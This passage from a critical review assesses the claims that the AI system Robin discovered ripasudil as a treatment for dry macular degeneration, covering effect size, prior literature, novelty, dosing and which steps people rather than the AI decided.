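Robin proposed treating the dry form by getting the support cells to swallow more. To test drugs for this effect, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) grew a standard line of human retinal support cells, ARPE-19, into a continuous layer. They added a drug, waited an hour, then added particles that glow only in the acidic compartments where cells digest what they have swallowed. Three hours later, a machine measured the glow of each cell.

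In the first round, a laboratory compound called Y-27632 made the cells glow more. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin used these results to propose more drugs, and the best of them was ripasudil, which also blocks ROCK. Japan approved ripasudil for glaucoma in 2014 (Okumura, Nakao and colleagues, 2017, *Rho Kinase in Eye Disease*).

### The claim and the size of the effect

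In the preprint's abstract, the team says it used Robin to identify "a novel treatment" for dry macular degeneration. Calling something a treatment implies practical use, but the evidence is an effect measured in a dish, two steps short of that. The abstract also calls ripasudil "a promising therapeutic candidate", which is much closer to the evidence.

The abstract also describes an experiment to explain how ripasudil increases phagocytosis, which found that the gene ABCA1 had become more active. The result is interesting because ABCA1 helps cells export fats. But the team ran that experiment with a different compound, Y-27632, before anyone had tested ripasudil. Nobody switched ABCA1 off to see whether the drug still worked, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that anything that increases phagocytosis might cause the same changes.

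The size of the effect is harder to find. Robin's own analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, meaning that treated cells glowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones. A person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The main text gives the human figure in brackets and refers readers to the supplement. The paper describes only one difference between the two methods, a correction for background glow that it calls minimal, so the gap is unexplained. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Nature's version gives 1.89-fold for Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold for the human one. The lower figures are more credible because two analyses now roughly agree on them.

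### What a simple method or an expert would have found

Nobody tested randomly chosen drugs, or an eye specialist's choices, alongside Robin's. The experiments therefore can't show that Robin chooses better than either.

Ghareeb and colleagues compared experts' rankings of Robin's proposals with those of the language model that Robin uses as a judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. The judge's rankings were therefore similar to the experts', though the experts weren't very consistent. When they saw the same pair of proposals again, they made the same choice only 61 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent.

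Once Y-27632 had worked, the obvious simple method for the second round was to look for approved drugs that also block ROCK. Only a handful existed, and two of them, ripasudil and netarsudil, were eye drops, so finding ripasudil would have taken minutes. Robin's harder task was the first round, when it had to choose phagocytosis as the target and Y-27632 as a way to increase it.

### What other researchers had already published

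Robin is meant to search the literature, so the usual question about leaked test answers matters less here than whether the idea had already been published, and much of it had.

In *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity*, Mao and Finnemann (2021) tested ROCK blockers on retinal support cells from rats. When the cells were deprived of a signal they need to swallow debris, the ROCK blocker Y-27632 increased their uptake about sixfold. In cells born without the receptor for that signal, it increased uptake 2.6-fold. Another ROCK blocker, H-1152, also worked. It differs from ripasudil only in having a small carbon group where ripasudil has a fluorine atom. Mao and Finnemann suggested using ROCK blockers, possibly as eye drops, to treat an inherited form of blindness.

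Others had linked ROCK to macular degeneration. *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases* (Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the case for targeting it in several retinal diseases, including this one. In *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor* (November 2024, six months before the Robin preprint), Catral, Tse and colleagues gave ARPE-19 cells a ROCK blocker and saw a 56 per cent rise in the compartments that cells use to recycle their own waste. They named ROCK as a possible target in macular degeneration and noted that regulators had already approved ROCK blockers for glaucoma.

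Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They cite the 2021 rat study, and they traced Robin's choice of Y-27632 to a single paper reporting that it helped sluggish support cells from human donors. They claim to be first only in the use of ROCK blockers in dry macular degeneration for their effect on phagocytosis, and none of these earlier papers contradicts that.

A reader should still be wary when Robin labels a drug as new. The team also published Robin's suggestions for ten other diseases. Although Robin was prompted to suggest drugs that were new to each disease, its glaucoma list includes ripasudil and netarsudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. It also suggested omaveloxolone for Friedreich's ataxia, a nerve disease, although American regulators had approved the drug for that disease in 2023.

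One AutoDiscovery team handled this step well after finding an apparent exception to a decades-old rule for estimating an atom's electric charge. The students traced the rule to the paper that first documented it, then looked for a published explanation of the exception and found none. They had an open question but had not yet made a discovery.

### The dispute over whether the idea was obvious

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, read the preprint and then searched online for earlier work by people. He told Tran that the system's value depends on whether such work exists, and that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. He found the tools interesting but doubted the claim of full automation.

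FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody else had proposed ROCK blockers for dry macular degeneration, and that the idea would have been very hard to reach without its agents. It conceded that this was no "move 37", the move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. Andrew White, a co-founder, took complaints that the idea was obvious in retrospect as a sign that people believed it. He also said the work would eventually help patients, which no experiment in a dish can establish.

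The 2024 study weakens FutureHouse's broad answer because it had proposed the same enzyme as a target and described a possible benefit to support cells, which matters most in the dry form. But Kording's point doesn't prove that the idea was easy to find. The rat study had been public for almost four years, and no group seems to have tried ripasudil for this purpose. As with Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails, specialists had the relevant findings and the AI combined them.

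The Nature version includes a better candidate for a new idea. Robin proposed increasing phagocytosis through the cells' daily clock, using an experimental compound called KL001. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), a FutureHouse post updated in 2026, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. The idea is further from use in patients than ripasudil, because nobody has given KL001 to people.

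### How many drugs the team tried, and against what

According to the preprint, the team tested five candidates in the first round and ten in the second, but Rodriques and colleagues say it tested ten in the first. The preprint's table of doses lists 20 treatments, counting a two-drug combination as one, which is consistent with ten in each round.

With that many attempts, a false success would be likely, so Ghareeb and colleagues used Dunnett's test, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers compare several drugs with the same control. Two drugs that block the same enzyme also worked, and the Nature version adds tests on cells derived from human donors. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

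The main control was cells that received only DMSO, the solvent used to dissolve the drugs. The team also used MFGE8, a natural protein that support cells use to recognise debris, as a positive control. Robin had also proposed MFGE8 as a candidate, so biologists would have learned little from a success with it.

The doses are a weaker point. The team tested each drug only at the highest dose it found in publications, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 for Y-27632. Ripasudil may have done better partly because its dose was five times as high. The experiment also could not show whether a drug's effect grew with the dose, and the team calls for tests at other doses.

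FutureHouse's own scientists built Robin and ran the tests, and Undark reports that the nonprofit launched a commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, in November 2025. These are good reasons to want an outside laboratory to repeat the work. Silvia Finnemann of the rat study is a co-author of the Nature version, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026). She brings expertise that the first team lacked, but as a co-author she can't provide an independent check.

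### Which choices people made

| Choice | Who made it for Robin |
|---|---|
| Disease | FutureHouse's team, which included an eye doctor |
| Biological process to target | Robin |
| Cell test | Robin proposed it, and the team replaced the natural retinal debris with ready-made particles |
| Drugs | Robin proposed and ranked them, and the team decided how many to test |
| Doses | The team, from published studies |
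| Follow-up experiment on gene activity | Robin |
| Data analysis | Robin, following experts' instructions, with a human analysis alongside |
| When to stop | The team |
| Write-up | Robin produced the main data figures, and people wrote the text |

Rodriques and colleagues wrote that the "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". Robin did make the most interesting choices, but "entirely" is too strong. One published prompt included advice on how to exclude dead cells, which statistical test to use and what chart to draw. Ghareeb and colleagues admit that the analysis depends heavily on such prompts from specialists. They also found that Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent that ran the process with a fixed script. Robin's freedom was in what it proposed at each stage.

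### Where to ask a specialist

A reader who knows nothing about eyes can do nearly everything described so far. Judging whether the cell test is relevant to the disease takes a specialist, who will probably give better answers to narrow questions than to "Is this paper any good?"

- Do ARPE-19 cells that swallow ready-made particles behave like cells in an ageing eye? Robin had suggested testing with natural debris.
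- Do patients' cells have a fault that this drug can repair? In normal rat cells that received the proper signal, Mao and Finnemann found that Y-27632 made no difference to an early step in swallowing. The drug may restore weak cells without improving healthy ones.
- Can an eye drop deliver enough ripasudil to the back of the eye, and does it affect other enzymes at that dose?
- Could it cause harm? Catral and colleagues found that their ROCK blocker reduced a protein that restrains the growth of blood vessels, and they warned that this might increase the risk of the wet form.

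Specialists also notice errors that outsiders miss. The preprint's table gives the dose of siponimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, as 10 millimolar, which is 10,000 times the dose of its close relative fingolimod. "Millimolar" is probably a misprint for "micromolar". If the printed dose is correct, it may well have poisoned the cells, and readers could conclude nothing about the drug from its failure.

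The students ran into a similar limit. One team gave AutoDiscovery 24,000 simulated designs for nuclear reactors, and about half of its hypotheses were illogical. The students traced the problem to the method, which judges surprise against real measurements, while their data were simulated. With real reactor data, the agent produced about 15 possible leads, and the students then had to check whether these made physical sense. Another team was building proteins that switch on under light. AutoDiscovery noticed that the successful designs held the light-sensitive part at a few strong points instead of many weak ones. This pattern matched every design the team had tested in the laboratory and a long-established principle of how proteins bind. The match makes the finding more believable but less new, and a reader would need to know the principle to recognize this.

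Ai2 built AutoDiscovery and chose which four of the ten projects to describe, so its account may make the tool look better than it is. But Ai2 also reports that the tool required more judgement from the researchers, which a developer has no obvious reason to advertise.

### What a sceptic should concede

A hostile reader could easily conclude from the 7.5-fold figure, the earlier studies, the high dose and the word "autonomously" that Robin produced only a well-publicized literature search.

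The paper does establish that an AI system, given the name of a disease, proposed a drug that then had the predicted effect on human cells. A person who analysed the data without relying on Robin's result also found the effect. A sceptic who thinks language models produce only plausible text would not have expected this. Earlier research on ROCK makes the result more believable, because a related drug had already worked in rat cells. The lack of patient trials counts against calling the drug a "treatment", but not against the claim about cells.

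The rewritten claims are still worth publishing.

| Subject | Claim as announced in 2025 | Claim the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Robin identified a novel treatment for dry macular degeneration | Ripasudil increased phagocytosis in human retinal cells in a dish, and its effect on patients with the disease is unknown |
| Size | 7.5-fold increase | Increase of roughly 75 to 90 per cent at one high dose |
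| Novelty | Nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease | Robin was apparently first to propose it for its effect on phagocytosis, after others had shown that effect with related drugs |
| Mechanism | The follow-up experiment helps to explain how ripasudil works | A related compound made the gene ABCA1 more active, and nobody knows whether this matters |
| Autonomy | Robin autonomously discovered and validated the drug | Robin proposed the target and the drugs and analysed the data, while people chose the disease, adapted the test, set the doses and ran the experiments |
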